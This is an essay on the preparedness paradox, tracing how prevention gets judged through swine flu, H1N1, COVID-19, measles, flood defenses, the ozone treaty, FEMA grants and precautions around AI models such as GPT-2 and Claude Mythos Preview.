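### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976, a new flu virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes the memo that made the case, which argued that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". The decision was urgent partly because manufacturers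 grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters.

President Ford announced the swine flu vaccination program in March, and Congress provided $135 million. By July, nobody had found another case for months. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study commissioned by the next health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) describe how Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, replied that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability still "unknown". Most specialists sensed that the odds were falling every week. If officials had put a number on the risk in March, they would have had to lower it by July, but without one they could keep calling the probability unknown.

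Vaccinations began on October 1. Ten days later, three people over 70 died soon after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. The deaths were a coincidence. The CDC estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so if a million of them get a vaccine, 100 or more will die within a day anyway.

The program ended on December 16, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because the vaccine raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives similar totals of several hundred cases and 25 reported deaths. That fall, doctors found one case of swine flu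 that they could not trace directly to pigs.

The preparedness paradox does not explain the criticism that followed, because critics were right that the vaccine had prevented almost nothing. Whether the decision was a bad one is a separate question, as the research on outcome bias makes clear. The flu pandemic of 1968 killed roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans. A similar one would have killed about 20,000 of the 40 million people who got the vaccine. If the vaccine had saved half of them, the expected benefit would have exceeded 20 deaths from side effects whenever the chance of a pandemic was above 0.2%:

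20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.002

Few experts in March would have put the chance that low. But the government had a third choice. It could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak, as one CDC adviser recommended at the time. Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. That argument was good in March but much weaker in October, after about eight months without another outbreak.

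#### What happened to the officials

News that Sencer had lost his job broke on February 7, 1977, while he was presenting the CDC's recommendations at a meeting. Many colleagues thought he was being punished for doing his duty. But according to Neustadt and Fineberg, the new administration had decided about a week earlier to replace him, partly because swine flu had weakened his position and partly because he had run the agency for more than ten years.

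Ford lost the 1976 election, but swine flu was hardly an issue in the campaign. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the affair had little effect on the general public, although officials, doctors and journalists remembered it as a "fiasco". The affair didn't turn the government against flu vaccination, and by 1978 officials were planning a permanent program for people at high risk.

### The 2009 flu pandemic

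The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 flu on June 11, 2009, and governments ordered vaccine in bulk. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed a report that criticized a "waste of large sums of public money" (PACE 2010). Paul Flynn, the British politician who wrote the report, called H1N1 a "pandemic that never really was", according to PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"*.

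Flynn's phrase is an exaggeration. The CDC later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. Ordinary seasonal flu kills a similar number, but this virus's victims were much younger on average.

A second inquiry, set up by WHO, came to a different conclusion. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the study of the 1976 program. Zarocostas, in *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*, reports that the panel found no evidence that drug companies had influenced WHO's decisions. But it found that WHO had managed its advisers' conflicts of interest badly and had described pandemics inconsistently, which gave people legitimate reasons for suspicion. The panel also concluded that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic, according to Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*.

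The two inquiries conflict less than they appear to, because a government can buy too much vaccine for a mild virus and still be unready for a severe one. It also has to order vaccine before it knows how severe the virus is. A contract that lets the government cancel later deliveries would cost more per dose but waste less if the virus turned out to be mild.

The French backlash may have affected later stockpiles. The press mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying too much, and the state's reserve of masks shrank from more than a billion in 2009 to about 117 million in early 2020. But France had also made employers responsible for supplying some masks, and many old ones had deteriorated. The United States handed out about 85 million high-filtration masks in 2009 and never replaced most of them, because officials spent their limited budget on other things. This suggests that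 stockpiles can shrink without a scandal over waste.

### Germany in the spring of 2020

Christian Drosten complained of a "prevention paradox" in April 2020, when Germany had brought its first wave of COVID-19 under control. He said Germans saw hospitals with room to spare and didn't understand why shops had to close. In remarks reprinted by CodeBlue, he said they "only look at what's happening here" and not at New York or Spain.

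Unlike in 1976 or 2009, anyone who read the news could make that comparison. By the end of April, Spain had reported more than 500 deaths per million people and Germany fewer than 100. Differences in timing, testing and the age of those infected explain some of the gap. But a much larger wave the next winter, which raised Germany's total to about 70,000 deaths by the end of February 2021, showed that the virus had been dangerous to Germans all along.

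Drosten received death threats and a package containing a capsule of liquid, with a note telling him to drink it and become immune. The Local's *Why Germany's coronavirus 'guru' is being targeted by lockdown critics* (2020) describes a social media image that put his face beside that of the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele.

The anger Drosten described came from a loud minority. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in early April, more than 90% of Germans approved of the restrictions on personal contact. Support for Chancellor Angela Merkel's party rose from under 30% in early March to nearly 40% in May, after the first wave had passed, so the government seems to have gained from its response.

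But the gain doesn't prove that voters were rewarding successful prevention. People often rally behind their leaders in a crisis, and the Italian prime minister's approval also rose that spring, even though Italy had one of the worst outbreaks in Europe.

#### How much the measures prevented

Germany's early success does not show how much each measure contributed. In *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Quinn, Connolly and colleagues argue that researchers mostly judged the measures by comparing actual events with a model's prediction of what would have happened without them. If the prediction was too pessimistic, the measures would look more effective than they were. Standard models assumed that everyone was equally susceptible at first, and most did not account for seasonal effects.

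A simple calculation shows how much the counterfactual matters. Suppose 1,000 people have just caught the virus and eight rounds of infection follow over about six weeks.

| | People each case infects | New infections in the eighth round |
|---|---|---|
| With the measures | 0.9 | 430 |
| Without them, if worried people stay home anyway | 1.5 | 26,000 |
| Without them, if nobody changes behavior | 3 | 6.6 million |

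The measures prevent a great deal in either case, but the third row makes them look about 250 times as effective as the second.

Published estimates vary almost as widely. In June 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that measures in 11 European countries had prevented about 3 million deaths by early May. Their model attributed the whole drop in infections to government measures, so it could not separate the effect of those measures from the effect of people's own caution. In 2022, the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reviewed earlier studies and estimated that lockdowns had reduced deaths in the first wave by 0.2%, a figure they later raised to about 3%. Epidemiologists objected that the review left out many relevant studies.

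Sweden, which had fewer compulsory restrictions, provides evidence for both sides. By the end of June 2020, it had about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway. From 2020 through 2022, however, its excess mortality (deaths above the normal level) was among the lowest in Europe.

Quinn and colleagues are not neutral, since each had objected to some part of the policies during the pandemic, but their point about counterfactuals is fair. There is strong evidence that people infected far fewer others once they had less contact, but much weaker evidence on how many lives any one rule saved. An Oxford-led study of 41 countries found that limiting gatherings and closing schools and universities had large effects, but that ordering people to stay home added little benefit. A German shopkeeper could therefore accept that the virus was dangerous and still reasonably doubt that closing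 the shop had helped much.

### Panic and neglect

Public-health specialists describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back once it ends. American budgets have followed this pattern. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 the figure was $675 million, about half the earlier amount after adjusting for inflation. Congress also voted $7.7 billion for the 2009 flu pandemic and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014, each time after the outbreak had begun.

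International funding followed a similar pattern. In 2011, Fineberg's panel recommended an emergency fund of at least $100 million and warned that none of its proposals was "more expensive than the cost of doing nothing" (AFP, *No evidence WHO in cahoots with vaccine makers*, 2011). WHO's member states set up such a fund only in 2015, after Ebola had killed about 11,000 people in West Africa.

Emergency money is a poor substitute for a steady budget. A health department with a large two-year grant can buy tests, but it will struggle to recruit good laboratory staff for jobs that end with the grant. When the next outbreak comes, it has to hire and train people again while cases are rising, much as a factory in the capability trap has to repair machines when it can least spare the time.

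In March 2025, the US health department tried to withdraw about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants from states and localities, saying it would no longer pay to respond to a "non-existent pandemic". Courts blocked many of the cuts. State and local health agencies also used some of this money for other diseases, and measles was already spreading in West Texas. According to investigations cited by Undark (2026), the administration was slow to release emergency funds in the first weeks of that outbreak but later sent vaccines and other help.

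The federal government has recently supplied more than half of state and local health departments' budgets. Michaud (2026) reports in *Measles Elimination Status* that these departments faced further cuts in 2026, and that in October the CDC offered them $100 million to respond to measles. This was less than 1% of what the government had tried to take back, although much of that larger sum was for COVID-19 work that would have ended anyway.

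Forgetting is only one possible reason for the neglect. Across-the-board budget cuts in the early 2010s reduced spending on many things besides epidemics, and the 2025 cuts came from an administration that wanted a smaller health department.

### Measles and the vaccine that hides it

Before the United States licensed a measles vaccine in 1963, nearly every American child caught the disease. By 2000, the country had eliminated it, meaning the virus no longer spread there continuously for a year or more. Parents now decide whether to vaccinate without having seen measles. They may know a child who had a fever after the shot, but nobody can identify which children would have died without it.

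PAHO's *Measles deaths down 88% since 2000, but cases surge* (2025) gives WHO's estimate that the measles vaccine saved nearly 59 million lives worldwide between 2000 and 2024. Like the estimates for COVID-19, this one relies on a model of what would have happened without the vaccine, but it is more secure because researchers have decades of measles records from before vaccination began.

Measles has since returned to the United States. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports 6,943 confirmed cases in 2026 as of December 3, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. The 2026 total is the highest since 1991, according to *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (Xinhua, 2026), and about 97% of patients were unvaccinated or had unknown vaccination status. The CDC lists 12 deaths, while state health departments count at least 15. On November 17, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO)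 withdrew the country's elimination status.

A small drop in vaccination was enough to make this possible. In the 2019–2020 school year, 95.2% of kindergartners had both doses, but by 2025–2026 only 92.4% did, according to Michaud. Two doses are about 97% effective, and in a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others. If everyone had the same coverage as kindergartners and mixed evenly, each case would infect this many people, using the lower figure of 12:

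- At 95.2% coverage: 12 × (1 − 0.952 × 0.97) ≈ 0.92
- At 92.4% coverage: 12 × (1 − 0.924 × 0.97) ≈ 1.24

An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer. Actual outbreaks depend more on local gaps in vaccination than on average coverage, because unvaccinated families often live near one another. Vaccination coverage among kindergartners ranges from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia.

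#### Forgetting, distrust and access

Measles vaccination coverage was 94.7% in 2011 and slightly higher in 2019–2020, then fell after the COVID-19 pandemic began. If parents had stopped vaccinating simply because measles had become rare, coverage should have slipped throughout the 2000s and 2010s. Missed checkups may account for some of the fall, but Michaud also points to declining trust in health authorities. In a 2025 poll by the health research organization KFF, almost 20% of adults thought it was probably or definitely true that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles.

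Forgetting and distrust can reinforce each other. A false claim that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles would have convinced few parents in 1960, when they could see the disease for themselves. Such claims are probably easier to believe when measles is rare, and distrust helps explain why more people believe them now than in 2011.

If parents skip the vaccine mainly because they have forgotten measles, outbreaks should bring them back to it. During New York's outbreak of 2018–2019, people in the affected areas received 60,000 doses within a few months. But officials had also made vaccination compulsory and fined parents who refused, so seeing measles may not have persuaded them.

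In other places, the main obstacle is getting the vaccine at all. Yemen, where years of war have damaged the health system, reported 22,483 measles cases in about six months of 2026, and parents there already know the disease is still around. PAHO (2026) reports that 22 of the 29 people who died of measles in the Americas in 2025 were Indigenous. Poor access to vaccination or treatment is a likely reason, though distrust of the authorities may also have contributed. A visiting nurse would help a family hours from the nearest clinic more than a campaign about the dangers of measles would.

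## Prevention that was paid for and credited

Parents can doubt that measles is dangerous because vaccination has kept them from seeing it. Floods are harder to forget where the river rises again and again. In the Canadian city of Winnipeg, the politician behind a flood defense later became a hero for it, although opponents had ridiculed it.

### The Winnipeg floodway

In May 1950, the Red River flooded more than 10,500 homes in Winnipeg and forced over 100,000 people to leave. Passfield (2001), in *Duff's Ditch*, puts the cost at C$126 million. In 1958, a royal commission recommended building a floodway, a channel to carry high water around the city, and two smaller works on a tributary. It expected the plan to cost C$72.5 million and to save C$2.73 for every dollar spent.

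The floodway's cost was nearly a year's revenue for the province of Manitoba, and Winnipeg would get most of the benefit. Duff Roblin had championed the project in opposition and became premier that June. Opponents called it "Duff's Folly" and said it would be about as useful as the pyramids.

Roblin got the national government to pay 60% of the floodway's cost. Crews finished it in March 1968 for C$62.7 million, of which Manitoba paid C$25.7 million. Roblin had won three more provincial elections by then, so the project did not ruin him politically. But he lost when he ran for Parliament in Winnipeg that June, in an election where the rival Liberals did well across the country.

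Gratitude for the floodway came after floods. According to Winnipeg Time Machine's *winnipeg floodway* (2007), critics kept mocking it because no serious flood came for a decade. Passfield's history contradicts this, reporting that the floodway protected the city in 1969, 1970 and 1974. The clearest early test came in 1979, when the river would have risen to within inches of its 1950 level without the floodway. More than 7,000 people upstream had to leave their homes, but the city stayed almost entirely dry. The Chamber of Commerce then put up a plaque crediting Roblin with "vision and perseverance".

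In April 1997, the Red River overtopped the dikes at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and fires destroyed buildings in its flooded downtown. When the crest reached Winnipeg about two weeks later, only thirty homes in the city flooded. Winnipeg residents had just seen what the river could do to a city, which gave them more evidence than most people get about what would have happened without prevention.

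Gary Doer, a later premier from a rival party, said, "We stand on the shoulders of Duff Roblin," according to ConstructConnect's *‘Duff’s Ditch’ offers Winnipeg flood protection*. Parks Canada's *Red River Floodway National Historic Site of Canada* lists the floodway as a national historic site since 2000.

The floodway received more funding as well as praise. After 1997, all parties agreed that the city needed more protection, according to *The Red River Floodway* (2009). From 2005, the two governments spent C$628 million (Government of Manitoba, *Red River Floodway*) on enlarging the floodway. It can now handle a flood expected once in 700 years.

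### How to estimate a loss that did not happen

A loss-avoidance study estimates how much damage a protective measure prevented in an actual flood. For a levee, the steps are:

1. Collect records of how much water came down the river and how high it rose.
2. Build a computer model of the flood with the levee in place, and adjust it until it matches the recorded water levels.
3. Take the levee out of the model and run the same flood again.
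4. Convert the depth of water at each building into repair costs, using data from past floods.
5. Subtract the damage with the levee from the damage without it.

Passfield gives enough figures to do the subtraction for Winnipeg in 1997. The city's main dikes rise 26.5 feet above the river's winter ice level.

| | Without the floodway | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest water level | 34.3 feet | About 24.5 feet |
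| Flooding in the city | More than two-thirds of Winnipeg | Thirty homes |
| Damage in the city | C$4 billion | Comparatively little |

The floodway lowered the water by almost 10 feet and prevented nearly C$4 billion of damage in this one flood. That was about 13 times its C$62.7 million cost after adjusting for the roughly fivefold rise in prices since the 1960s, or about 64 times without the adjustment.

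The C$4 billion is open to dispute. A provincial minister put the damage avoided in 1997 at C$6 billion, according to Winnipeg Regional Real Estate News' *Red River Floodway expansion underway*. Such estimates rely on a model of the flooding that was prevented, which researchers can't check against water marks as they can a model of the flooding that occurred. Small assumptions about buildings also matter. Suppose a study assumes that a levee kept three feet of water out of 1,000 houses worth $200,000 each, and that this much water does damage equal to 25% of a house's value. It would estimate that the levee saved $50 million. If the floors were actually a foot higher than the study assumed, and two feet of water does 18% damage, the levee saved $36 million.

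Critics can also ask what people would have done without the protection. The number of dwellings in Winnipeg tripled between 1950 and 1997. Without the floodway, some people might have built on higher ground, or the city might have raised its dikes. A model that takes the Winnipeg of 1997 and removes only the floodway leaves out these responses, so it overstates the savings.

The floodway had help in saving the city. In 1997, crews built a 15-mile extension to one of its dikes in 72 hours, and without the extension the water might have flowed around the floodway's gates. The gates also backed water up outside the city, which contributed to the flooding of more than 125 homes at Grande Pointe. A complete study would subtract that damage from the savings.

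Healy and Malhotra's estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 avoids some of these problems, because it compares spending and damage across counties instead of modeling particular floods. It also includes places where no flood came. Loss-avoidance studies can only be done where there was a flood, so they can make prevention in general look better than it is.

Suppose 100 towns build identical levees, and each town has a 2% chance of a major flood every year. After ten years, about 82 of the levees will never have faced a major flood, and after fifty years, about 36. All 100 towns made the same decision on the same evidence, but only those that had floods can show that their levee prevented damage. Winnipeg's floodway is famous because the city has needed it repeatedly. A list of celebrated successes therefore leaves out a lot of prevention that was just as sensible, so it can't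 show how often prevention gets credit.

### Dutch flood protection

It took a disastrous flood for the Netherlands to find a way to justify spending on dikes without waiting for another flood. On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the southwest and killed 1,836 people. Rizzardi (2019), in *Money, Mandates, and Water Management*, blames the country's failure to maintain the dikes. The government engineer Johan van Veen had warned for years that many were too low.

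The government appointed a committee within weeks, and parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958. Building the new dams and storm barriers took until 1997. The barrier across the Eastern Scheldt estuary alone cost about €2.5 billion, partly because fishermen and environmentalists persuaded the government to replace the planned solid dam with gates that stay open in calm weather.

The committee also worked out how much safety was worth buying. For example, if a flood would do €100 billion of damage, reducing its yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 saves an average of €90 million a year. The committee recommended defenses for the most populated stretch of coast that could withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years.

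Parliament put safety standards like this one into law in 1996 and required regular inspections. In 2011, about a third of the main defenses failed to meet the standards. A failed inspection gives officials a reason to spend money even if the land behind the dike hasn't flooded for generations. Since 2017, the legal goal has been to reduce each resident's chance of dying in a flood to no more than 1 in 100,000 a year by 2050.

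In 2008, a second committee proposed a dedicated Delta Fund to protect long-term work from yearly budget disputes. The fund now provides more than €1 billion a year, and regional water boards raise their own taxes. The proposal came 55 years after the last deadly sea flood, but there had been more recent reminders of the danger. High rivers had forced about 250,000 Dutch people to evacuate in 1995, and Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans in 2005.

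The Dutch standards and taxes seem to keep flood protection going without public gratitude. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that Dutch people largely took their safety from floods for granted.

### The Montreal Protocol

Damage to the ozone layer is invisible from the ground, so scientists needed instruments to detect it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s.

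In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996. Some American officials resisted the treaty, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. But the Senate approved it 83 to 0, and Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, soon announced that it would stop making CFCs. Agreement was easier because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes.

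A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the world $235 billion by 2060 and bring $459 billion in benefits to fishing, farming and materials. The benefits figure does not include the more than 300,000 deaths from skin cancer that the study estimated the treaty would prevent.

Scientists can measure whether the treaty is working. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has fallen since. In 2022, a United Nations-backed assessment predicted that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066. Measurements also exposed cheating. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

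These measurements have not persuaded everyone. Tabarrok's critic could call the ozone warnings a false alarm partly because ozone over populated regions fell by only a few percent, and skin cancer takes decades to develop. Tabarrok notes in his Marginal Revolution post that people often call the protocol the world's most successful international agreement, but he is not surprised that they don't credit it for cancers that never happened.

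Researchers estimate how many cancers the treaty prevented by modeling the atmosphere with and without it, an approach similar to the one used for prevented flood damage. In a 2009 simulation by a NASA-led team, CFC production grew by 3% a year and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Countries might have restricted CFCs even without the treaty once they knew about the ozone hole. That would reduce the treaty's share of the credit, but the danger from CFCs would be just as real.

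### A US program that a court had to rescue

In 2018, Congress created Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), through which FEMA pays for protection before disasters. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) reports that applicants asked for $15.7 billion over the first four rounds, more than three times what was available, and that FEMA selected 1,940 applications worth $4.6 billion.

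On April 4, 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending the program, which it called "wasteful and ineffective". The borough of Highlands, New Jersey, which has about 5,000 people, had been expecting $12 million toward a $16 million plan for drains, pumps and wetlands. The grant was nearly as large as the borough's annual budget. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes how local officials split the plan into parts and looked for ways to pay for them.

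Voters had little finished work to defend. By March 2026, FEMA had committed only about $1 billion, or 22% of the money for the projects it had selected. For the latest of the four rounds, it had committed 4%.

Twenty states sued FEMA in July 2025. The agency's acting head told the court that it had not ended the program, "contrary to publicity otherwise". On December 11, Judge Richard Stearns ruled that FEMA had ended the program unlawfully. According to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA’s Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*, he found that the agency had broken the law by redirecting BRIC money to relief and by refusing to provide a minimum amount for prevention each year.

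The ruling did not immediately restart the program. In March, Stearns (2026) acknowledged in *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order* that FEMA had kept the money in its mitigation account, but found that the agency still had not reopened applications. FEMA then offered $1 billion, with a deadline of July 23, according to FEDagent's *FEMA Restarts BRIC Disaster Grant Program after Federal Court Order*. PBS's *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program* reports that FEMA's notice now promised to move federal investment away from "reactive post-disaster spending".

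FEMA is funding BRIC projects again, but slowly. FEMA (2026) announced $896 million in disaster grants on October 21, of which $2.7 million, or 0.3%, went to BRIC projects. The largest share went to repairs and other costs of past disasters. In November, FEMA approved more BRIC projects in North Carolina, according to WWAY's *FEMA approves more than $187 Million for North Carolina toward hazard mitigation* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that reviews took seven to nine months and that FEMA had gone 11 months without any awards, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026).

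The administration still supported some prevention. The NonProfit Times' *Cities, Nonprofits Can Apply For Federal Disaster Mitigation Programs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 FEMA announced more than $160 million for other pre-disaster projects. In October, FEMA offered $400 million to reduce flood damage to insured buildings.

Legal protection therefore helped, but less than it does in the Netherlands. The American law reserves money for prevention, and the court could stop FEMA from spending it on something else. But the ruling did not require FEMA to approve any particular grant or prevent it from replacing BRIC with another program. Dutch law sets the level of safety the dikes must provide, so officials have not met their duty until the work is done.

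### Do governments build before the flood or after it?

Winnipeg and the Netherlands both built their main defenses after a catastrophe. *Learning to Live With Flood Risk* (2026) tests whether this is the usual pattern among Florida's 67 counties. An earlier version, Hines's chapter in the 2023 dissertation *A World with More Water*, compares what counties did after damaging floods with what they did after FEMA updated their flood maps. A county that plans ahead should respond to a new map without waiting for a flood.

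Hines measured each county's flood defenses by adding up 15 years of spending on them, with a deduction for wear:

stock = Σ spending_(t−j) × (1 − 0.0152)^j, for j = 0 to 14

Here t is the current year and j is how many years ago the county spent the money. If a county spent $10 million 14 years ago and nothing since, its stock is about $8.1 million. By this measure, 31 counties had no flood defenses in 2019.

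Hines then examined which counties had any defenses between 2010 and 2019, and how much those counties had. Counties with more property in danger, or more frequent floods, were no more likely to have defenses. But two years after a flood that led to insurance claims of $40 per resident, a county was between 1% and 18% more likely to have defenses than one without flood damage. New maps had no clear effect on whether a county had any defenses.

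The maps did seem to lead counties that already had defenses to build more. In the year a new map took effect, these counties had between 1.7% and 71% more flood infrastructure than they otherwise would have. That range is very wide. FEMA also tends to update maps first where the risk is high, so some of these counties may have been planning to build anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that a flood prompts a county to start building defenses and that better information then leads it to build more.

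The evidence that floods prompt counties to start paying for defenses is fragile. Floods do more damage where defenses are poor, which could distort the comparison. Hines's tests suggested that this was not a problem, but when he corrected for it anyway, the effect of floods was no longer statistically clear. The measure misses anything a county paid for more than 15 years earlier, so a county that finished its drains in 1990 and has not flooded since could count as having done nothing. It also leaves out defenses that cities or special districts built.

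Some counties may also have understood the danger but lacked the money for flood defenses. Counties with more poverty were less likely to have them, as were counties where a typical homeowner would have paid a larger share of the cost.

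## AI warnings that no disaster followed

Unlike a county that can look up how often its river has flooded, AI companies have no record to consult for a model more capable than any before it. People who warn about such a model are therefore guessing at harm nobody has seen. In three cases since 2019, people feared serious harm from AI, took precautions and saw no disaster. Each outcome has four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

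| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The danger was small | Little harm even where people took no precautions |
| The precautions worked | More harm where people took fewer precautions |
| The harm is delayed | The same kind of harm grows as better models spread |
| The harm happened unseen | Investigators keep discovering old cases, often by chance |

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing with several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

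Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and many researchers laughed at the claim. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked on Twitter whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might also spread fake news. OpenAI had been more cautious than the headlines. In its announcement, it described its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and admitted that the decision might be a mistake.

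In November, OpenAI reported that it had found people discussing misuse on public forums but had seen no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. The model could have been useful to a propagandist. In one test, readers gave its news stories an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10.

The best evidence that the danger was small comes from two recent graduates of Brown University, who built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. They put it online in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no widespread misuse followed. OpenAI's caution probably did not prevent a disaster either, because anyone who wanted such a model could already download one.

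Some of the harm OpenAI described did come later. The company NewsGuard counted 49 websites filled with AI-written news in May 2023 and more than 1,000 two years later. But their owners had much better models than GPT-2, and a nine-month delay in 2019 did not stop them. Some spammers may have used GPT-2 without anyone noticing, though a large campaign would probably have left traces.

### AI and the 2024 elections

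About half the world's people lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. Less than two weeks later, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

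Governments and companies responded quickly. In February, US regulators ruled that automated calls with AI voices were illegal without the recipient's consent, and 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in elections. The political consultant behind the Biden call was fined $6 million. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the election.

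Later studies found few signs that AI fakes had mattered. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in elections that Wired magazine had collected. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 AI fakes that spread widely during Britain's election, and no evidence that they had changed the result. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

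The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted this in October 2023. They argued that people who want false stories already have plenty, while most other people see very few, so a larger supply would make little difference. Because they made the prediction beforehand, the quiet year is better evidence for their view than it would be if they had offered the same explanation afterward.

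There is less evidence that the precautions worked. From August 2024, the chatbot Grok produced realistic images of the American candidates with few restrictions, and these images do not seem to have affected the election. Many of the 250,000 refused requests for pictures of candidates may have been meant as jokes. The fine for the Biden call may have discouraged imitators, though nobody has measured this.

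The studies could only count fakes that someone had noticed, and phone calls and private messages are hard to monitor. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a party leader circulated two days before the vote. His party lost, and nobody knows whether the recording affected the result. The main danger may also turn out to be persuasion by chatbots rather than fakes. In experiments published in Nature in December 2025, a conversation with a chatbot could change voters' opinions of candidates more than campaign advertising usually does.

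### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations. It offered up to $100 million in free usage so they could repair their software before attackers had such a model.

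#### How capable the model was

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, the code or inputs that take advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute also found the model a step up from earlier ones. But the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Tom Quinn of the news site Digit.

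It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Epoch AI points out that spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than those tools.

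Some skeptics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. This would be good evidence that the danger was small if the models were equally capable. But Epoch AI found that some comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests where both models scored close to the maximum. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits.

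#### How many flaws got fixed

Finding a flaw prevents harm only once someone repairs it. In October, Anthropic said its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure came from a survey of some partners and does not show how many flaws they had fixed.

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, and its public ledger of these scans looks much worse. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that by November 2 the ledger showed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, or about 0.6%. The company called this "a staggering failure".

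Most of those findings had never reached anyone who could fix them. Figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) imply that Anthropic had reported about 5,100 to maintainers, who had fixed about 4% of them. Anthropic said it did not have enough people to check the rest. Maintainers were also short of time, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many reports also wasted maintainers' time. Of the 34 reports that curl's maintainer had assessed by November, 19 described no security flaw.

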